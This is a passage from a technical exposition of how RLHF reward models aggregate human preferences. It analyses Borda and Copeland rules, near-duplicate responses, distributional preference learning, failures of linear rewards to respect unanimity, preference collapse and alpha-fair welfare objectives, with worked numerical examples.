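Siththaranjan and colleagues give another way to write the Borda score, as an average percentile. The score of $y$ is the fraction of sampled responses that a person likes less than $y$, counting equally good ones as half, averaged over everyone. The problem is that this score does not change when a person's least favourite response goes from mildly annoying to disastrous.

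The Pell Grant case turns on this. Let 80 per cent of the college-application chatbot's users be well off, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in one illustration, and suppose that a paragraph about the grant costs each of them 0.05 in utility because it wastes their time. For the other 20 per cent, it is worth 0.80. On average the paragraph is worth

$$0.8 \times (-0.05) + 0.2 \times 0.80 = +0.12,$$

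so the chatbot should include it if the aim is the highest average. In the comparisons, however, the version without the paragraph wins 80 per cent of the time, and the fit scores it 1.39 higher. If the paragraph were worth ten times as much to the poorer students, the data would be identical. The chatbot could still serve them if their messages mentioned their income, since the reward model would then see it. A student who does not know that the grant exists has little reason to mention it.

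The same thing can happen even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a population with three options. The first is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and 0 to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everybody. The first has the highest average, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each of the others. The fit still ranks the second option first, because 90 per cent of people prefer it to the third.

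The intensity of people's preferences may not always deserve to count. People who feel strongly may be wrong, or may want things that others have good reason to resist, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that treats all rankings alike limits how much any one person can demand, but this limit came with the loss function rather than being chosen by the developer for that reason.

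### When the fit agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, with a mild condition on its shape. Roughly, this means that no response may be more divisive than another, and that someone's unusual liking for one response must not help predict what they think of the others. These conditions are plausible for small differences of taste in wording. They fail in the Pell Grant example, where one response matters enormously to a few people and the alternative does not.

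The rankings also agree, approximately, when choices are very noisy. If $\beta$ is small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, and

$$P(y \succ z) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{4}\,\big[\bar{u}(y) - \bar{u}(z)\big],$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average utility across people. Hesitation reveals intensity, because a person who barely prefers $y$ will choose it only slightly more than half the time. In the example with $\beta = 1$, B beats A in 50.6 per cent of comparisons even though 55 per cent of people prefer A, and B has the higher Borda score however often each response appears. The drawback is cost. It would take about 27,000 comparisons between A and B for a lead that small to exceed two standard errors.

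No method can recover average utility from pooled comparisons in every population. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a short proof for people who always choose what they prefer. Option $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and $-1$ to the rest, and in another it is worth 1 to half and $-3$ to the rest. Both populations split evenly between $a$ and $b$, so their data are the same, but $b$ is better on average in the first and worse in the second. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Even with just two such people and unlimited data, every method will in some cases give scores arbitrarily far from the average of their utilities. A developer who wants the highest average utility therefore needs a different kind of data, not just a different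 algorithm.

### The sampled responses affect the winner

Borda scores depend on the competitors, so the winner can change when nobody's preferences do. With general sampling shares, the example gives

$$\text{Borda}(A) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.05 - 0.30\,D(C).$$

B ranks first when C makes up more than one sixth of the sampled responses, and A ranks first when C makes up less. C never ranks first. It affects the result only by giving B easy wins, so a developer who filtered C out as a weak response would put A first.

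Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler case in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Three people out of five prefer blue to red, so blue wins. Then green becomes available. The three rank it last, while the other two rank it between red and blue. Under the Borda count, red now gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. This switch violates the condition in Arrow's theorem that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the case to argue for maximal lotteries, a rule that picks a probability distribution over responses and would keep blue.

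The economist Eric Maskin considers that condition too strict. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines the weaker version he proposed, which lets the number of candidates a voter ranks between two options affect the result. That number can be a clue to how strongly the voter prefers one option to the other, because someone who puts several candidates between their first choice and a rival probably cares about the difference. The clue is accurate in the running example, where Group 2 places C between B and A, and its utilities for B and A are far apart, at 0.9 and 0.2. If its utilities for A and C were 0.80 and 0.85 instead, it would rank the responses in the same order and B would still win, but A would now have a higher average utility than B, by 0.12.

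The clue is more useful in an election, where all voters see the same short list of serious candidates, than in preference training, where the list is usually whatever a language model happened to generate. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that models rarely generate responses with traditional values. The absence of those responses can change how the remaining ones rank against each other.

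This dependence can also reverse the ranking between rounds of training. Suppose a developer trains the policy on the example at $\lambda = 0.1$ and then collects new comparisons between responses the new policy generates. The new policy rarely generates C, so A now scores higher than B. The first reward model favoured B and the second favours A, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the annotators had changed their minds.

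A person can also help their favourite response by ranking its main rival last, even if they don't think it is the worst, because a third response matters so much. This is a known weakness of the Borda count.

### Near-duplicates

Paraphrases change the sampling shares without adding anything new. If there are five versions of A, one B and one C, and people are indifferent between the versions, C's share falls to one seventh. Each version of A then scores 0.514 against B's 0.507, so A wins. A also wins, by 0.543 to 0.536, if there are instead five versions of B, one A and one C. Copying B therefore helps A too, because the copies reduce C's share in both cases.

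Language models routinely produce such duplicates. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, and each can appear in many wordings, orders and lengths. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but close variants are harder to find. The number of variants depends more on the model that generated them than on anyone's preferences.

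Procaccia and colleagues define a fitting method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one has only a small effect. The two must get nearly equal scores, and the scores of all the old responses must hardly move. They proved that the standard fit fails this test and proposed a weighted loss that passes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

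The last term, of strength $\gamma$, penalises large scores. Each response $y$ is a point in a space where similar responses lie close together, and its weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of that space nearer to $y$ than to any other sampled response. Most of a near-copy's weight therefore comes from the original. In Procaccia and colleagues' illustration, three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a point close to the third corner gives that corner and the new point a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two corners lose little.

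The resulting scores rank responses by a weighted Borda score, with $w$ in place of the sampling shares. If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, the five versions of A split one third, and B wins again with a score of 0.583.

To test the idea, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average score under the standard loss from romance to art, while the averages under the weighted loss stayed roughly the same. The team designed the test to expose the problem, using responses that divided unusually sharply by topic, so it does not show how often near-duplicates cause this problem in real datasets.

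The guarantee requires enough comparisons of every pair of responses, but in the Paris test, as in much real data, each response appeared only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, though the result then depends partly on how the groups are chosen. They also assume that each person values similar responses almost equally. Two answers that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug are almost identical as text, but a reader is unlikely to value them equally.

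More fundamentally, someone has to choose the space in which responses are compared. If C occupied less than a sixth of it, A would win under the weighted loss as well. A response far from all the others gets a large weight whether or not people care about the difference. The method stops accidental repetition from affecting the ranking, but whose preferences prevail then depends partly on how similarity is measured.

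### Taking the majority vote first

When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this. This step changes the voting rule, because $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 1 if most people prefer $y$ and 0 if most prefer $z$. The proof above still applies, but with equal sampling a response's Borda score now depends only on how many majority contests it wins. Ranking by that number is called Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

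Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, proved that this version ranks a majority winner first whenever one exists, even if the developer samples some responses more often than others. If the majorities run in a circle, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$, there is no majority winner, and the ranking again depends on how often each response is sampled.

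The drawback of Copeland's rule is that it discards the size of each majority. In the earlier case of 100 people, the 40 who preferred response $b$ kept $a$'s lead down to 0.41. A majority vote removes their preferences from the data. Only the penalty on large scores then limits $a$'s lead, so the trained policy will give $b$ even more rarely. This makes Copeland's rule a greater concern for minorities than the Borda count.

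Majority voting also requires large panels. With panels of three randomly drawn people, A would win the vote against B only 57 per cent of the time, and B would still get the highest score across many such panels. A overtakes B only once panels reach 19 people. A label from three people therefore makes the comparison less noisy but doesn't reliably show what the majority prefers.

Some other voting rules cannot be computed from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed from pairwise results. Suppose one person ranks three responses $b, a, c$ and another ranks them $c, a, b$. Every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the two rankings are $a, b, c$ and $c, b, a$, but now one person ranks $a$ first, whereas before nobody did. A developer with only the pairwise results therefore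 cannot tell how many people rank each response first.

### A defence of the standard method

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it fails such basic tests of majority rule. They answer that the tests assume several people judge each pair, whereas companies usually pay only one person per comparison to save money. Each recorded $P(y \succ z)$ is then 0 or 1, so the standard fit and Copeland's rule give the same ranking. If one response beats all the others in the recorded labels, the fit gives it the highest score.

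The theorem is correct, but when each pair is judged only once, the majority label is just one person's choice. In the running example, if a different random person judges each of the three pairs, B wins 36 per cent of the time, A 30 per cent and C 9 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The fit therefore follows the recorded labels, which favour B more often than they favour the response most people want.

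A real reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If similar choices between a blunt and a tactful answer come up on many of them, the model will tend to average over the different people who judged them, so its ranking of kinds of answer will probably resemble a Borda count again. The theorem covers only one prompt, so it doesn't rule this out. Much of RLHF's success also has a simpler explanation, which is that all reasonable voting rules pick the same winner when nearly everyone agrees, for example that a response should address the question.

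Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets, and recommend the majority-vote loss for developers who can afford several labels per pair.

### Looking for hidden disagreement

A developer could also keep the standard data and try to find out where a single score is misleading. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning (DPL) for this. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each response a whole distribution of possible utilities. In the simpler of two versions this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the loss for a comparison in which $y$ beats $z$ is

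$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fraction inside compares the difference in means with the combined spread. If a response wins about half its comparisons against strong and weak competitors alike, a single score fits it poorly, and the model can lower the loss by giving it a large spread. The other version divides the range of utilities into ten levels and gives each a probability. In both, the spread is meant to capture differences between people or criteria, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

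A single number summarises a dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in utility that depends on the response itself, and the rest depends on hidden context. In the running example, $r^2$ computed from the true utilities is about 0.02, because the three responses have similar average utilities and almost all the variation depends on who is asked.

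Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the criterion could be inferred from the prompt. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. The ten-level version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without any input indicating that the data was mixed. However, 0.53 was the value for the mixture in the normal version and for harmlessness data alone in the ten-level version, so a developer can only compare datasets measured with the same version.

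DPL also has a harder limit. It learns from anonymous comparisons, which cannot distinguish people who waver from people who firmly disagree, according to Saravanan and colleagues' result described earlier. A developer can use a large spread to decide where to investigate, but finding its cause requires asking the same people again or recording who they are.

The team also used the spread to make decisions. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25 per cent of pairs. For the ten-level DPL model, the rate was 32 per cent when the team scored each response by the mean of its distribution and 13 per cent when they used the first percentile. With the first percentile, accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent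 for the standard model. A harmful answer may score very well on one criterion and very badly on the other, and the low percentile reflects the bad score.

Scoring by a low percentile works well when the hidden context is a safety criterion. When the context is a group of people, it gives great influence to whoever likes a response least. In the running example, it would favour C, which has the lowest average of the three but gives every group at least 0.5.

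## What changes when everyone shares the same parameters

The proof that the standard loss ranks responses by Borda score assumes that the model can set each response's score independently. Real reward models can't, because one set of parameters produces the scores of all responses to all prompts, so raising one score changes others too. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen, but it also removes guarantees that hold when scores can be set independently.

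The simplest model of this kind is linear. It describes each response $y$ by a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y).$$

Developers get a model like this when they freeze a language model, use its internal representation of a response as the features, and train only a new last layer.

A linear model can produce only some rankings. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight reverses it, so the middle response never comes first. Suppose the feature is level of detail, and A, B and C in the running example have values 2, 1 and 0. With free scores, B came first. With a single weight, the best fit to the same comparisons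 is 0.31, which gives A a score of 0.61, B 0.31 and C 0. The annotators' choices are the same, but A now wins because of how the model describes the responses.

### Ranking a pair against everyone's wishes

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This violates unanimity, also known as Pareto optimality, which every standard voting rule satisfies. The standard fit with free scores also satisfies it, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score.

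Ge and colleagues used six responses in their proof, but four are enough. In this version, each response has two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of people value detail at 1 per unit and warmth at 2. The other third dislike detail, at −1 per unit, and don't care about warmth. Everyone compares every pair and always picks the response they prefer.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority | Fitted score |
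|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.867 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.538 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y. The majority likes the extra warmth more than it misses the detail, and the minority prefers less detail. But the weights with the lowest loss are 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for warmth, so Z's lost detail outweighs its extra warmth and Z scores below Y.

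The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs determine the weights. Y and Z are so similar that any reasonable weights give them nearly equal scores. Each comparison between them adds about 0.69 to the loss whichever one is ranked first, so ranking them correctly hardly lowers the loss. If Z differed from Y by 0.1 on each feature instead of 0.01, the best weights would be 0.09 and 0.64, and Z would score higher than Y.

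Confusing two nearly identical responses does little harm in itself, but the model applies the same weights to new responses. A change that removes one unit of detail and adds one unit of warmth would benefit everyone by 1 but lower the reward by 0.12, so training would push the policy away from it.

The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and most other convex losses, including the hinge loss. The published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which Nasipuri and colleagues say can be corrected. Taking the majority vote on each pair first makes the fitted ranking follow the majorities whenever a linear reward can do so, but it doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes violates unanimity.

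They also designed a rule that does satisfy it. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position it takes the responses that some set of weights could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule always finds a ranking if each annotator's ranking is linear in the features, which their model assumes. Using it also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and few will be in a large pool of annotators.

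Unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that, without unanimity, a response could earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

A more flexible model would avoid the problem in the example above, because any model that can score the four responses freely ranks Z over Y. But Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail on a larger set of responses, as can neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters. For polynomials, they start with two responses at exactly the same point and work out the scores that a free fit would give to all the responses. They then position the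 other responses so that one simple function produces those scores and no other polynomial of that degree does. Finally, they move the two responses slightly apart, in a direction that every voter likes but along which the function decreases. The construction needs four responses for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that transformers of fixed size can fail in the same way.

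They also found conditions under which linear rewards satisfy unanimity. The comparisons must cover every direction in feature space equally, and the two responses in each comparison must be equally far apart. A developer can meet the second condition by rescaling the differences between features, which is enough to put Z ahead of Y in the example above. Covering every direction equally is much harder, especially for a language model with thousands of features. Even when both conditions hold, the fit can go against consistent majorities, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If people fall into two camps, strict majority rule would switch entirely from one camp's preferences to the other's as support passed 50 per cent, and a developer may prefer something in between.

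These proofs show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. Nasipuri and colleagues have some evidence from a real dataset that recorded each annotator's choices. They trained a linear reward with a penalty for going against unanimous or majority preferences, and the resulting reward violated 16 per cent fewer of those preferences than the standard linear fit. At least some of the standard fit's violations can therefore be avoided without a more flexible model.

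### Finer distinctions expose more disagreement

Richer features also have a drawback. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates it with three responses and two yes-or-no features. Response A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. Two thirds of choices favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A.

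A model that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses equal scores because they have the same value for that feature. A model that uses both features can score all three differently, but no scores fit the data. Each response would need to score $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the next, with the first following the third, but the differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

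Dong and colleagues split the loss into two parts. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest loss any predictor could reach, $p$ the true share of choices for one response over another, and $\tilde p$ the average of that share over all pairs that look the same to the model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

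where $\Delta r$ is the difference in scores. The first part measures what the model loses by failing to distinguish responses, and the second measures how badly single scores fit the preferences that remain visible. In the example, the best possible model has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison either way. With one feature, all of this belongs to the first part, and with two features, all of it belongs to the second.

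Dong and colleagues proved lower bounds on the two parts that move in opposite directions as the representation becomes finer. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If a finer representation keeps every distinction that the coarser one made, a model can ignore the extra features, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. Any increase must come from limited data, restrictions on the scores or imperfect training. The split is more useful for working out what a larger model could fix. More features can reduce the first part, but no model that gives each response a single score can remove a cycle in people's preferences.

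### Averaging people instead of comparisons

A developer who knows who made each comparison could fit separate parameters to each person and then average the parameters. If utilities are linear in the features, the averaged parameters give exactly the average of everyone's utilities. A pooled fit averages people's choices instead, which can lead to the opposite decision.

Suppose there is one feature, and the responses in each comparison differ by one unit of it. For 80 per cent of people the parameter is $+1$, so they mildly prefer more of the feature. For the other 20 per cent it is $-5$, so they strongly prefer less. The average parameter is

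$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2,$$

so the response with less of the feature has the higher average utility. The pooled data, however, contain the average of the choice probabilities:

$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) = 0.585 + 0.001 = 0.586.$$

The pooled fit matches this 58.6 per cent share with a parameter of $\log(0.586/0.414) \approx +0.35$, which favours more of the feature. The minority already picks the option with less of the feature over 99 per cent of the time, so stronger feelings would barely change the data.

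The result also depends on how different the compared responses are. If they differ by only 0.1 units, the minority's choices become less certain and reveal more about how strongly they feel, and the pooled parameter is −0.18, close to the true average. The parameter changes sign when the difference reaches about 0.37 units. Two developers could therefore ask the same people about the same feature and train models that behave in opposite ways, because one developer showed people responses that differed more.

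Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, credit Shirali and colleagues with showing that pooled training introduces a term that depends on the variance of preferences. A standard approximation shows how variance enters. If people's utility differences for a pair have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the pooled score difference is roughly

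$$m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - 2\sigma(m)\big)\,v.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $m$, so it moves the fitted difference towards zero and can change its sign. In the one-feature case, $m$ is −0.2 and $v$ is 5.76, which gives about +0.09. The sign is right, but the value is well below 0.35 because the approximation leaves out how lopsided the population is.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million participants in Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They then averaged these models' parameters to get a single summary model.

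Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, also learned each person's preferences separately. Earlier studies of organ allocation had mostly asked which of two patients should come first. This team asked people to compare the overall results of two allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. People may have clear views on these results without knowing which rule for ranking patients would achieve them. The algorithm chose each question based on the person's earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per participant. The team then combined the participants' weights into one utility function and searched for a policy that maximised it. The current US policy achieved 66 per cent of the best result possible with full knowledge of future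 patients and donors, and the optimised policy achieved 95 per cent. These figures are calculated with the learned utility function, so they don't show that its weights are right. Linear weights seem a reasonable choice, since none of the language-model methods the team tried predicted participants' answers more accurately, even when given participants' written explanations.

Averaging also has a weakness. Someone's choices depend on the product of $\beta$ and their utilities, so a fitted parameter of −5 could belong to a person with a lot at stake or to one who answers very consistently. If people never make mistakes, their choices give no information about the overall size of their parameters. Zilberstein and colleagues deal with this by scaling each person's weights to add up to 1. Similar scaling in the one-feature case would turn −5 into −1 and change the average to +0.6, which again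 favours the majority. A developer who averages parameters must still decide how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### Measuring a model by its effects

Parameters are also an awkward measure of how a model affects people, because doubling them does not double anyone's benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues get around this by describing a model by what its choices deliver. For a choice $z$ between two responses, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in their features. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$. Its impact is

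$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big],$$

the average amount of each feature it delivers beyond what a coin flip would. If person $n$ has parameters $\theta_n$, their gain over a coin flip is

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n)\,\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big] = \theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta).$$

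Person $n$'s parameters $\theta_n$ don't depend on $z$, so we can take them outside the average. Welfare is therefore linear in the impact. It is a weighted sum of the impact's components, with $\theta_n$ as the weights.

According to the main theorem, when there are finitely many kinds of choice, the possible impacts fill the inside of a convex shape with flat sides. Each point inside corresponds to exactly one set of parameters, apart from changes that affect none of the choices. Models approach the boundary as their parameters grow and their choices become certain. Choosing a model therefore means choosing a point in this shape, and maximising average utility is a linear optimisation problem. Guaranteeing a person or group a minimum level of welfare adds one linear constraint. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify maximising average utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

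In the one-feature case, the impact is a single number between −0.5 and 0.5:

| Model | Impact | Gain for the 80% | Gain for the 20% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.43 | −0.02 |
| Highest average utility | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled fit does worse on average than a coin flip, and the only model that harms nobody is the coin flip itself.

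Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that, if the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, a pooled fit has the same impact as picking a random annotator for each choice and doing what that person would do. Reweighting the data can therefore help only by changing the vote shares. In the one-feature case, the pooled parameter turns negative once the minority supplies 32 per cent of the comparisons, and it reaches the true average of −0.2 at 39 per cent.

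The team then fitted linear preferences to each participant in four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, donated food deliveries, Moral Machine's trolley problems, and chatbot responses from Meta's Community Alignment data. They compared the model that has the highest average utility to a pooled fit, models with a minimum level of welfare, and a random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship. The table shows how much average utility the random dictatorship loses relative to the model with the highest average utility. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, and accuracy is how often the linear models correctly predicted held-out choices.

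| Dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

These losses also apply to pooled training if annotators always choose what they prefer and contribute equally to every question, because a pooled fit then has the same effect as a random dictatorship. The more evenly people split, the more average utility this method loses.

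Among the 2,387 annotators compared in the chatbot data, the model with the highest average utility, the pooled fit and the random dictatorship all left some people worse off than a coin flip would. Setting a minimum level of welfare protected these people but lowered average utility, and a higher minimum lowered it further. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that loss.

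The figures for trolley problems are uncertain. An accuracy of 60 per cent is not far above chance, and the individual models' predictions had an average log loss of 1.01, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting even odds. Errors in estimating people's preferences can look like disagreement between them, so the 41.8 per cent loss may be an overestimate. The food data came from only 19 people. The kidney results are the most reliable because they draw on hundreds of comparisons per person. Allowing nonlinear preferences improved the kidney predictions, but assuming linear ones would have reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent.

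### When a small lead becomes near certainty

So far, the impact of a pooled fit assumes that the model picks responses as often as the scores predict people would. Policy training usually changes that. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and a share $p$ of people prefer $a$, the optimal policy has

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

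This is why the 60 to 40 split described earlier stays the same at $\lambda = 1$ but becomes about 98 to 2 at $\lambda = 0.1$, which raises the 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power. The table shows how often the policy gives the majority's response for other splits.

| Share preferring $a$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
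| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Researchers use the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of the minority's response. It can happen even when the reward model has learned the population's preferences perfectly, so more or better data won't prevent it. It also makes other errors worse. In the one-feature case, training at $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the impact of the pooled fit from 0.09 to 0.47. The minority's loss relative to a coin flip grows from 0.43 to 2.35, and the average loss grows from 0.02 to 0.09.

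A remedy known as preference matching replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where the entropy $H$ is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The optimum is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp(r(x,y))$. With two responses, this gives $a$ a probability of $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, exactly the share of people the reward model predicts will prefer it. It is the same result as training at $\lambda = 1$ from a reference policy that gives all responses equal probability.

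That creates a practical problem for language models. Most possible strings of text are nonsense, and there are so many that together they could take most of the probability even if each had a low score. The method therefore has to exclude implausible text, which brings back some dependence on the model used to determine what is plausible.

With more than two responses, a policy can match the scores without matching people's first choices. In the running example with free scores, preference matching produces A 36 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 19 per cent, but the shares of people who rank them first are 55, 25 and 20 per cent. The policy reproduces the compromise in the pooled fit, which scores B highest.

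When each person gets only one response, matching satisfies fewer people on average than always giving the majority's choice. With a 60 to 40 split in favour of $a$, always giving $a$ satisfies 60 per cent of people. Giving $a$ 60 per cent of the time satisfies $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52$ per cent, because people often get the response that the other side wanted. But each member of the minority gets their preferred response 40 per cent of the time instead of never.

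## Choosing between total, balanced and worst-case welfare

Whether a policy should always give the majority's response or sometimes give the minority's depends on the welfare objective. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the population and gets utility $u_g$. The utilitarian objective is the weighted average of the utilities, Nash welfare is their weighted product, and maximin considers only the lowest one:

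$$\sum_g s_g u_g, \qquad \prod_g u_g^{\,s_g}, \qquad \min_g u_g.$$

Nash welfare favours balance because a product drops sharply when one factor is close to zero. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the second has a Nash welfare of 1.73, compared with 2 for the first.

All three objectives belong to one family, which economists call alpha-fair:

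$$W_\alpha = \sum_g s_g\, \frac{u_g^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_g s_g \log u_g.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the logarithm of the weighted product, which ranks responses as Nash welfare does, and as $\alpha \to \infty$ the ranking approaches maximin. A small gain for someone who already has $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, a gain for someone at 0.1 counts 5 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.5, and at $\alpha = 2$, 25 times as much. Ding and colleagues used this family, with $\rho = 1-\alpha$, to decide whose answers to buy. Their setting of $\rho = -5$ corresponds to $\alpha = 6$.

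The next table applies the family to the three-group example. To make the rows comparable, each entry is the utility that would produce the same welfare if everyone had it.

| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.52 | B |
| 1 (Nash) | 0 | 0.505 | 0.519 | C |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.52 | C |
| ∞ (maximin) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C |

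The choice switches from B to C at an $\alpha$ of about 0.92. A, the majority winner, never comes first.

Nash welfare and maximin agree here only because the table considers one response at a time. A policy can mix responses, and if $u_g$ is a group's expected utility under the policy, the three objectives lead to three different policies:

| Objective | Mix of A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
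|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
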